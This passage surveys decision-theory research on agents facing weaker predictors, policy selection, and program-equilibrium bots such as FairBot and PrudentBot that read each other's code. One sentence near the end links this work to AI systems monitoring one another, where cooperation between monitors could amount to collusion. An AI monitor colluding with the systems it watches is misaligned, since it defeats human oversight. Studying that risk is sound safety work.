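One repair is for the agent to search first for short proofs that it will *not* take some action and, if it finds one, to take that action. If its proof system proves only truths, it will never find such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. This search also rules out misleading proofs. A proof that one-boxing yields nothing, combined with the proof that it yields $1,000,000, would prove that the agent does not take one box. If neither proof is longer than *L*, the agent can rule this out by checking proofs up to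 slightly longer than 2*L*.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Drescher describes an agent choosing between two options. Option A pays 10 if a statement G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B pays 5. The agent gives G a probability of 0.1, so A should be worth about 9. But if the agent is certain that it will take B, it can consistently believe that G would probably be true if it took A. It then values A at less than 5, takes B, and never discovers the error.

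### Two formal cases

Whether a proof-based agent cooperates with a weaker predictor depends on whether the predictor has less time to search for proofs or has weaker axioms. Two versions of Newcomb's problem separate these cases by using PA and ZFC. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is the stronger system and can prove that all of PA's theorems are true.

Both versions rely on the same lemma. If a program always returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it stops within *N* steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. A proof is short here if its length grows with the number of digits in *N* rather than with *N* itself. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does. Conversely, if the program returns 1, the finite record of its steps gives a PA proof that it does.

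In the first version, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length *N*. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action it finds such a proof for. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes. The predictor searches PA proofs of any length until it finds a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box if the proof shows that the agent will take one box.

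This agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. By the lemma, it can prove that if it takes one box, PA proves that it does. The predictor will find that PA proof and fill the box, so taking one box yields $1,000,000. The agent never finds a proof that another action yields more. If it found a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, it would immediately take both. PA could then prove this from the record, so the predictor would leave the box empty and the agent would get $1,000. ZFC would have proved something false about a finite calculation, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

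The second version swaps the two search methods. Now the agent searches PA proofs without limit, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length *N*. The predictor's program is the one that stops after a bounded number of steps, so the lemma applies to it, and ZFC can prove that PA proves whatever the predictor forecasts. The predictor can therefore reason as follows:

- If the forecast is one box, the agent will prove that the box is full and that taking both yields $1,001,000. It will take both.
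- If the forecast is two boxes, the agent will prove that the box is empty and that taking both yields $1,000. It will find no proof of anything better, so it will take both.

The agent takes both boxes in either case. The proof of this is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | All PA proofs |
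| Predictor's search | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* |
| Forecast and choice | One box | Two boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The same results hold without a limit on proof length if both sides have oracles and one oracle is more powerful than the other. In both settings, the agent does well when it has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power, because the agent can then prove that the forecast will match its choice but cannot work out what the forecast is.

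The agent that takes both boxes proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and it cannot prove that taking one box would yield $1,000,000. It relies on a one-sided set of conditional statements about an action it does not take. One could defend its choice by noting that PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that its predictor is reliable and perhaps should not give up $1,000. But an agent that merely lacked grounds for trust would be unable to prove what taking one box would yield, so lack of trust does not explain what this agent proves.

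### Giving in to a weaker player

The same weakness appears in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Vladimir Slepnev (2011) between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing.

The human doesn't know how UDT works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human expects the agent to foresee a 9 and choose its best response, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, since anything higher would pay nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the player with more predictive power loses. Being unable to predict the agent in detail helps the human in the same way that moving first would.

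It matters here what the human is responding to. Suppose the agent had a policy of writing 5 whatever the human wrote. It would get $5 from everyone who responded by writing 5, and nothing from everyone who still wrote 9. This is better than a certain $1 if more than a fifth of the humans it might meet would respond. If they are all acting on a general belief that strong predictors give in, a tougher policy changes nobody's number and the agent loses its dollar. So the agent needs to know how far the human's reasoning tracks its policy, and it has to consider this before it simulates the human. Once it knows that the human has written 9, writing 1 is the only way to get anything. (When both players can reason like this, each has a motive to commit first, which is a problem for games between two predictors.)

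### A predictor with a time limit

In the *limited predictor problem*, the predictor runs the agent's program for *N* steps instead of searching for proofs. It forecasts the agent's choice if the agent has made one by then, and two-boxing if the program is still running. To get the million, the agent has to choose one box within *N* steps. We can assume that *N* leaves it time to read the problem.

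If the predictor can follow an agent's calls to a halting oracle, the agent can easily prove that the forecast will match its choice. The oracle answers at once, so the agent's program is short and the agent can prove that it will finish in time. From there it proves that the forecast will be correct, and takes one box.

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for this proof itself, and it usually can't find it in time. Suppose the predictor's time limit *N* is a random number with 100 binary digits. A random number has no shorter description, so the predictor's code needs about 100 bits to state the limit. Any proof about the predictor has to include that code, so the proof is longer than 100 bits. An agent that tries every possible proof in order of length has to go through more than 2^100 of them, but *N* is less than 2^100, so the predictor runs out of time before the agent finds the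 proof. Giving the predictor more time doesn't help, because each extra digit doubles both *N* and the length of the search.

The obstacle disappears if *N* is huge but easy to describe. A number like 10^(10^(10^10)) takes only a few symbols to write, so a proof about the predictor can be short, and the agent can find it long before time runs out. This requires the agent to track its own running time and account for it when working out what the predictor will do.

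The argument rules out only agents that try every proof in turn. A program that immediately takes one box solves every version of the problem but is useless for anything else. The difficulty is to write a general program that works out *whether* to take one box before the predictor runs out of computing time. An agent that can reason about its running time could at least treat it as part of its choice, picking both an answer and when to give it. In this problem, giving the same answer earlier never hurts.

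### Is the problem fair?

If the predictor rewards agents for being simple, losing may not count against UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong accepts that Newcomb's problem meets this condition but doubts that the "agent simulates predictor" problem does. Its predictor can forecast an agent correctly only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so two agents that would both take one box could get different amounts.

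One answer is to count the time an agent takes to decide as part of its behavior. The limited predictor then rewards a behavior that any agent could adopt, which is taking one box promptly. Another answer is to imagine a long series of such games in which the predictor learns from the earlier ones. It would eventually recognize an agent that always takes one box, however complicated its code, so only the agent's policy would matter in the end.

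Fairness is probably the wrong test, too. The problem is a simplified model of bargaining between unequal players, much as Newcomb's problem is one of cooperation, and real bargaining does not exclude people who know less than their opponents. If agents will often face weaker predictors, we want a decision theory that does well against them, whether or not the problem is fair. Doing well here might require a theory that does badly elsewhere. An agent could avoid this by first identifying the kind of problem it faces and then picking a suitable theory, but identifying the problem also takes computation, which the agent must finish without learning the forecast and while the predictor can still follow what it is doing.

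### Keeping the forecast unknown

Since the agent loses by knowing the forecast, we might try to design it so that it can't learn the forecast too soon. One proposal adapts the repair for misleading proofs, in which the agent keeps itself from predicting its own choice by threatening to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. In the adapted version, the agent keeps itself from predicting the predictor.

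The proposal assumes that the predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent adopts the rule that it will take both boxes if it proves, within the first *M* steps, that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. A sound predictor can forecast one-boxing only if the agent takes one box, so the agent can never find such a proof within those steps. In that time, it can still prove that *if* it takes one box, the predictor will forecast this. It acts on this result as soon as it finds it, so it never runs the simulation.

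*M* can be tiny compared with what the agent could calculate, and the predictor has to understand only these early steps. This reduces the agent's advantage over the predictor, but the idea is a sketch, not a general solution. It relies on a predictor that forecasts one-boxing only when it has a proof, so it would not help with one that guesses well from a rough model, as most imperfect predictors do.

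Another approach gives the agent probabilities for mathematical statements it has not proved. The agent estimates the value of giving each possible output and chooses one early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning. This handles the basic problem, but small changes cause trouble, such as requiring the agent to also report the forecast correctly to win its prize. The agent must then choose a box before simulating the predictor and write its report afterwards, so it would need some way to divide its output into parts and decide which to settle first.

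A worse problem arises when the predictor uses stronger axioms that the agent is not sure are consistent. The agent may be so confident of taking one box that it would treat taking both as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so the agent might then expect to find the box full if it took both. The method seems to behave well only if the agent doesn't trust itself too much, and that lack of trust would be a serious handicap in any plan with several steps.

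### Policy selection

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes a more general way of deciding early. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs, much like a market in which traders bet on whether the statements are true. Pₙ denotes the inductor's beliefs at stage *n*, when the agent has to act. An agent that chose the best action according to Pₙ would already know a weaker predictor's forecast, so it would take both boxes.

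Demski's agent stops at a much earlier stage, *m* = *f*(*n*), and chooses a policy there. If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, for instance, an agent that will think for a million stages chooses its policy after about 20. A policy in this case is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent picks

π\* = the policy π with the highest value of Eₘ(*U* | policy = π),

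where Eₘ is an expected value according to the early beliefs and *U* is the agent's utility. It then goes on thinking until stage *n*, and takes the action π\*(Pₙ). So the agent still uses everything it learns, but in a way that it settled before it learned it. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead, so that it can discover what happens when it does something unusual. This prevents the mistake in Drescher's example with options A and B, where the agent always takes the worse option and never finds out.

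In Demski's version of agent simulates predictor, the predictor runs the same kind of inductor as the agent, up to some intermediate stage *g*(*n*). It knows less than the agent will know when it acts, but it can work out which policy the agent selected at stage *f*(*n*) if *f*(*n*) is sufficiently small compared with *g*(*n*). When the agent selects its policy, it doesn't yet know the forecast and can tell that the forecast will depend on that policy. It therefore chooses to take one box, and sticks to this after simulating the predictor. If the two stages were reversed, the agent would already know the forecast when it chose its policy, and it would take both boxes as before.

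This predictor does not have to be exactly accurate. If the agent settles on one choice over a long series of problems, the predictor eventually gets it right every time. The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 percent likely to take one box, the agent can do so with a probability just above 95 percent and collect about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its estimate, each additional percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 and costs $10, so the agent does best to take one box every time.

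Demski describes a problem with the same structure, in which an agent's creator wants someone to plant flowers. The creator examined the agent's code and ran it only because the agent would predictably plant them. But the agent doesn't value flowers, and planting them lowers its utility. If it reasons from the fact that it exists, it has no motive to plant any. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether its creator ran it, and it would rather exist and plant flowers than not exist, it plants them. This works only if the agent's earliest beliefs leave open whether it exists. An agent that starts with axioms describing itself may know that it exists before it can choose any policy.

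Demski's policy selection is similar to an earlier idea called UDT 2, which nobody has defined precisely. Like UDT 1.1, UDT 2 compares whole policies, but it represents them as programs, and the agent decides how long to think before choosing one. Policy selection can be defined because it replaces that open-ended decision with a fixed function *f*, which determines how updateless the agent is.

Policy selection also offers an answer to the dispute over logical counterfactuals. We can easily say what would happen if the agent took one box because we see the problem from outside and can imagine different agents in it. The agent lacks this outside view, and once it knows enough, only one course of events remains possible from its perspective. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent can recover most of the outside view by going back to a stage when it knew less and conditioning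 on each policy from there. Each stage gives a different account of what depends on the agent's choice, and none is uniquely correct.

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick", and it fails in some cases. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses only as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. Demski sketches a proof, using Löb's theorem from logic, that the agent will eventually refuse to cross except when experimenting, however slowly *f* grows. Paul Christiano was not convinced by the sketch.

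### How early is early enough?

Policy selection works only if the agent chooses its policy at the right time. If it thinks for too long, it learns the forecast, but if it stops too soon, it commits to a policy based on beliefs that may be worthless. Logical inductors are the best theory we have of uncertainty about mathematics, but they guarantee good beliefs only in the long run and almost nothing about the beliefs at any early stage.

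The agent can reduce the risk by adopting a policy of thinking longer before it commits to anything else. But it has to use its early beliefs to judge that waiting is wise, so those beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for such problems at the start and settle its response as soon as it finds one. Demski answered that the agent's earliest beliefs would not be good enough for it to recognize them.

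This problem reflects a difficulty in UDT itself. Under UDT, an agent chooses by its prior, which for Dai meant ignoring what it observes. But proving a theorem also rules out things the agent used to consider possible, so thinking longer is a kind of updating. The agent could not think at all without updating in this sense, but if it updates freely on its calculations, it will take both boxes against any predictor it can simulate.

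Counterfactual mugging shows this most clearly if we replace the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega looks up the trillionth digit of pi, asks for the $100 if it is even, and decides whether to pay out the $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that has never calculated the digit treats it like a fair coin, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950.

Now suppose the agent calculates the trillionth digit of pi and finds that it is even. With a coin, UDT still counts the world where the coin landed the other way, because the agent's prior includes a program for each result. But the digit is the same in every program, so the agent can keep giving weight to the odd case only by treating as possible something it has proved impossible.

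An agent that uses policy selection pays if the digit is too hard to calculate at the stage where it chooses its policy. If the digit is easier, a slower-growing *f* will still make the agent pay, but the agent will take longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because an agent that pays even when the facts are easier to calculate has to take wilder possibilities seriously. At the extreme, somebody could ask the agent for $100, saying that they would have paid it $10,000 if the first digit of pi had been 4.

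The agent also has to consider how Omega picked the digit. Someone who already knows the digits of pi could pick an even one on purpose and then ask for the money. If the agent thinks there is a probability *r* of this, and that Omega otherwise picked without looking, a policy of paying is worth

$5,000 × (1 − *r*) − $50 × (1 + *r*) = $4,950 − $5,050 × *r*.

The agent should therefore pay unless it is more than 98 percent sure that the choice was rigged. It would have to be much more careful if the prize were smaller. A bet on a fact that anyone can look up is also easier to rig than a bet on a coin that nobody has tossed.

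### Commitment or information

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that nobody will find a general rule for choosing the right moment. For each fact it might learn, an agent can choose whether to let its actions depend on that fact. Doing so lets the agent respond to the situation it is really in, but others who foresee its response may exploit it, and the agent may fail to act as its earlier self would have wished. An agent that works out the digit of pi can use it to answer a quiz question, but if it also uses the digit to decide what to say to Omega, it loses a bet that looked good beforehand.

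The agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If this choice depends on what the agent has learned, a predictor can exploit that dependence. Otherwise, the agent has fixed the choice in advance and is again relying on its prior.

Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Knowing a fact could leave it worse off only if someone punished it for learning that fact. Soto agreed that such an agent is free to learn, but said he meant the choice of which facts its *actions* should depend on. The agent has to make this choice using its prior, and agents with different priors will make it differently.

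Yudkowsky is right about facts that the agent can foresee. If it has already considered that the digit might be even, it can learn the digit and pay anyway. His answer helps less when the agent has to calculate to have a sensible prior at all. A past self that knew almost no mathematics would have had few useful wishes about what to do with a theorem it could not yet state.

Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto replied that adding such levels gives more protection against learning too much but leaves the first decision to even cruder beliefs. He thinks the general problem is unsolvable, because to know exactly which facts to ignore, an agent must either have already thought about all of them, which is too late, or have been lucky with its prior. He thinks the best we can do is study which rules tend to work for the problems that agents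 are likely to meet. There are many possible rules, because an agent can ignore one fact and use another, and the resulting theories do not form a single scale from less to more updateless. For that reason, Soto titled another post, published two days after that one, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*.

One commenter on Soto's post proposed that the agent should update on everything it calculates and on nothing it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it could still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It would refuse Omega when the bet is on a digit of pi, but the commenter expects such bets to be rare. If they were common, the agent could bind itself another way, such as by building another agent to act for it.

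A drawback of the proposal is that the agent still takes both boxes from any predictor it can simulate. To commit to taking one box in time, it would have to anticipate the problem before thinking much about it. Calculation and observation may also not be as different as the proposal requires. Drescher had earlier given the example of an automatic theorem prover. Someone who reads on its screen that a conjecture is true has learned a mathematical fact by looking at a physical object. Similarly, an agent could learn a forecast by running the predictor's code itself, reading the result off another computer, or looking in the box. Under the proposal, the agent should update in the first case but not in the third, and it is unclear what it should do in the second.

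Soto believes that almost all thinking is probably safe in practice. He worries about bargaining between agents, where one agent might regret learning what another has decided.

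## Can two agents that predict each other cooperate?

In bargaining, each side may try to predict the other. The simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program must predict the other, including what the other will predict. If each does this by running the other's code, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

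### Program equilibrium

R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard found a way around this in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz found the same solution in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the opponent's code and returns a move. Their program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Under the payoffs from the game against a copy, two CliqueBots get 2 each, while any other program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects.

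Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines as a set of programs in which no player can get a better payoff by changing only its own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes his more general result that programs like CliqueBot can sustain any outcome the players could reach in the original game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst.

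All of this is consistent with CDT, because a player's choice of program causally affects what the opponent's program does. As with agents that rewrite themselves, the theories differ only once the program is running and must choose a move.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Adding a comment to one of two copies makes them defect against each other.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

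*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing code with searching for proofs. Its FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Since PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. His proof uses Löb's theorem, according to which PA proves a statement of the form "if PA proves P, then P is true" only when it also proves P.

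Take two FairBots that different people wrote. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the first program's code, if PA proves B, then A is true. By the second program's code, if PA proves A, then B is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so both are true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B are true".
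4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore proves that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. They cannot both defect, because a FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation.

The argument for Löb's theorem is short. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P".

1. If PA proves L, it also proves that it proves L. Putting these together, it proves P.
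2. PA can follow step 1, so it proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves P".
3. Combined with the original supposition, this gives a proof of "if PA proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
4. PA can then prove that it proves L, and P follows.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* retells the FairBot proof as a story about two people, replacing "provably cooperates" with "cooperated the day before". Suppose you defected today because I betrayed you yesterday. That means I defected yesterday even though you had not defected the day before. But I would have defected only because you had betrayed me that day, so you would have both defected and not defected on the same day, which is impossible.

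FairBots can cooperate without deciding whether they are copies of each other, even if they are written in different programming languages or use different systems of axioms. This matters for agents that are similar but not identical, which seem to lose their logical dependence if each intervenes only on its own program's output.

FairBot as defined cannot be run as a program, because no procedure can always tell whether a proof exists. A practical version checks only proofs up to some length. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, which implies that two of these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

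### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because many things in the world behave like unconditional cooperators without being owed anything in return. In their deliberately silly example, a cold virus could have mutated into something worse but did not, and nobody would repay it by infecting their friends.

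Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to recognize FairBot as a suitable partner. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PA could show that no such proof exists only by proving its own consistency. PA cannot do this if it is consistent, but PA+1 can show it because it takes PA's consistency as an axiom.

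This table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other programs against every opponent except CliqueBot, against which only CliqueBot itself does better. But Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to reward or punish any behavior. Their TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. And because its foresight is limited, any program of PrudentBot's general type that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some sufficiently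 slow variant of FairBot.

### Trusting programs and failed searches

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) warn in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the outcomes of such games are often hard to guess. One of their open problems involved CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, and FairBot exploits CupodBot, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot.

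*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses symmetry to prove this for searches of limited length. Its proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels, so swapping the two words throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CupodBot. Since two FairBots cooperate, two CupodBots must defect. When FairBot plays CupodBot, the swap exchanges both the players and their moves, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

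FairBot defects when its proof search fails, and a program with a limited search has to give up at an arbitrary point. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, transhumanist_atom_understander proposed a program that looks for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. The first attempt, posted on November 28, 2026, failed because the program cooperated with a copy of itself but never found a reason to defect, so it would search forever against DefectBot.

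Five days later, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) reported a version that can do both. Its reason to cooperate is that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists. Its reason to defect is that, in a numbered list of all proofs, a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own. This program cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, without a cut-off, but it still cooperates with CooperateBot. The author found the two conditions by trying many combinations on a computer and cannot explain why they work. The result shows that a program can defect because of something it has proved, but not yet how to design such programs for other games.

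### Simulation and misreading

An agent may be unable to find proofs about an opponent whose program is hard to analyze, such as a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that only needs to run its opponent. This program cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

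When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a chance *e* of stopping at every level. It contains 1/*e* programs on average, counting the original. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, and each of the others copies the one it simulates, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

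Defectors benefit from the outright cooperation and earn 1 + 2*e* on average. If *e* is at most one half, this is no better than the 2 they would get by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also showed that the program cooperates with FairBot, and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates opponents that occasionally cooperate with DefectBot. Two players can therefore pick different designs from this group and still cooperate.

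This analysis assumes that a simulation always shows what the opponent would do. We can make our own calculation for imperfect reading. Suppose each reading is wrong with probability *m*, independently of the others, so that the program mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. Let *p* be the probability that one of these programs cooperates with another. Then

*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*) · [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*],

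which gives

*p* = (*e* + (1 − *e*)*m*) / (*e* + 2*m*(1 − *e*)).

With *e* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.01, each program cooperates about 86 percent of the time. The players run separate simulations, so both cooperate in only about 74 percent of games. A 1 percent error rate lowers cooperation this much because a chain contains 19 readings on average, and any odd number of mistakes turns the cooperation at one end into defection at the other.

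| Chance that each program cooperates | *m* = 0.1% | *m* = 1% | *m* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 5% | 98.2% | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| *e* = 20% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| *e* = 40% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% |

Cooperating outright more often shortens the chain and leaves fewer chances for error, but it also makes the program less responsive to its opponent. The program's chance of cooperating is higher against a cooperator than against a defector by (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*m*). With these payoffs, that difference must exceed 0.5 for cooperation to yield more than defection. It is 0.93 in the main example and 0.54 in the bottom right cell, so cooperation yields more throughout the table.

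However, misreading destroys the equilibrium. In the main example, a player who submits another copy of the program gets 1.86 on average, while one who submits CooperateBot gets 1.98, because CooperateBot never retaliates for a mistaken defection. If both players switched to CooperateBot, each would do better by defecting.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a related difficulty for agents that can't use Löb's theorem to reach agreement because they predict with probabilities instead of proofs. Its NicerBot cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects its opponent to. The post notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because an opponent can defect a little more often than NicerBot does and still get full cooperation.

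Simulation also becomes harder with more players. If each program simulates two others, every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average, and for small *e* the number of simulations grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's result.

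### How much do the players need to know?

Prediction can be imperfect because programs misread each other or because each sees only part of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied both full and partial transparency, with eight programs in the main analysis and up to twelve in checks of the results. Two of the eight ignore the opponent, four simulate it and two search for proofs (CupodBot and DupocBot, their name for FairBot with a limited search). They used the proof checker Lean to prove the outcomes of all but two pairings, which depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be. For those two, they assumed one answer and then repeated the analysis with the other.

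With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third contains a symmetric equilibrium in which players choose at random among three programs and both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

The next experiment simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population of the eight programs ended up fully cooperative. FairBot sometimes took over completely but more often shared the population with CooperateBot and a program resembling tit for tat. With ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation.

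Under partial transparency, each program receives probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with exceeds a threshold, called its caution level. The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removed, from none to all. At a caution level of 0.8, with information based on how programs behave, mutual defection was still the only equilibrium outcome when 47 percent of the uncertainty was removed. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the change came at 14 percent, or at 7 percent if the information was based on similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

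These percentages come from a small set of hand-picked programs, and the sharp threshold depends on how the unresolved pairings turn out. The same paper gives a more general result about pure equilibria, in which neither player chooses its program at random. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only pure equilibria are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. An agent can therefore know a great deal about its opponent and still have no reason to cooperate, if what it knows would be the same however the opponent acted. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this partly because AI systems may have to monitor one another, and cooperation between the monitors could be collusion.

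Language models can also read an opponent's strategy, though imperfectly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to interpret an opponent's code, since no procedure can verify the behavior of every possible program. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary language instead of code, and a model decides whether each would share some money with another or keep it all. If a strategy of sharing with anyone who would share in return meets a copy of itself, it is consistent for both to share or for both to keep the money, just as FairBot seems to have two consistent outcomes. No theorem selects one here, but the model chose sharing.

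In Glass's game, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A cooperative player therefore loses far more when others mistake it for an exploiter than when it shares with someone by mistake, so it has a strong reason to be easy to read. But ordinary code has proved difficult to read. In a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored the code and played at random.

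### Why UDT may not extend to several agents

FairBot and its relatives are programs that people designed for a particular game. UDT is supposed to be a general theory, but Abram Demski, who proposed policy selection as a workable substitute for it, argues that two UDT agents have no reliable way to arrive at cooperation on their own.

A UDT agent does well against an opponent that simply responds to its prediction of the agent, because the agent can choose a policy with that response in mind. But two UDT agents cannot both choose first. Each wants to settle its policy before the other does, and also to know how the other's policy will depend on its own. Choosing a good policy is harder than choosing a good single action, and trying to commit first leaves less time to do it.

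Two UDT agents also have no prior in common. A single UDT agent can coordinate with itself because it judges its behavior in every situation by the same prior. Two people usually hold similar beliefs because they have learned about the same world, but under UDT they choose using the priors they had before that learning, and we have no reason to expect those priors to match. The agents could study each other's priors, but that would be the kind of learning they are trying to postpone.

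Even agents that understand each other perfectly must settle on one of many equilibria. Tennenholtz's result allows a huge range of outcomes, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium in Duclaux and colleagues' fully transparent game. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games, counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot only create a new coordination or bargaining problem. They find it easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize.

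Game theorists often suppose that players reach an equilibrium by learning from repeated play, as the simulated populations did. An agent that chooses its policy before learning anything can't do this. It could imagine many rounds of the game and learn from those, but then it is in effect playing a repeated game, which has many equilibria, including some that are bad for everyone.

Demski presents this as an intuition, not a proof. FairBot is a partial counterexample, because two FairBots cooperate without any experience of each other, but only because their designers had already decided which outcome to look for. No theory can promise good results against every opponent, since the best strategy depends on which equilibrium the others are aiming for. A theory of choice for one agent can at least identify the best policy given the agent's beliefs, but it is unclear what beliefs two UDT agents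 should start with about each other.

### Races to commit

Wanting to go first can lead to disaster. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 3 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if both go straight, each gets 0.

Suppose one driver thinks there is a probability *r* that the other will wait, predict what the first will do and respond, and that otherwise the other has already committed to going straight. Committing to go straight is worth 3*r*, because a driver who responds will swerve. Giving way is worth 1, so the first driver commits if *r* is greater than one third. If both drivers start with an *r* greater than one third, both commit and crash.

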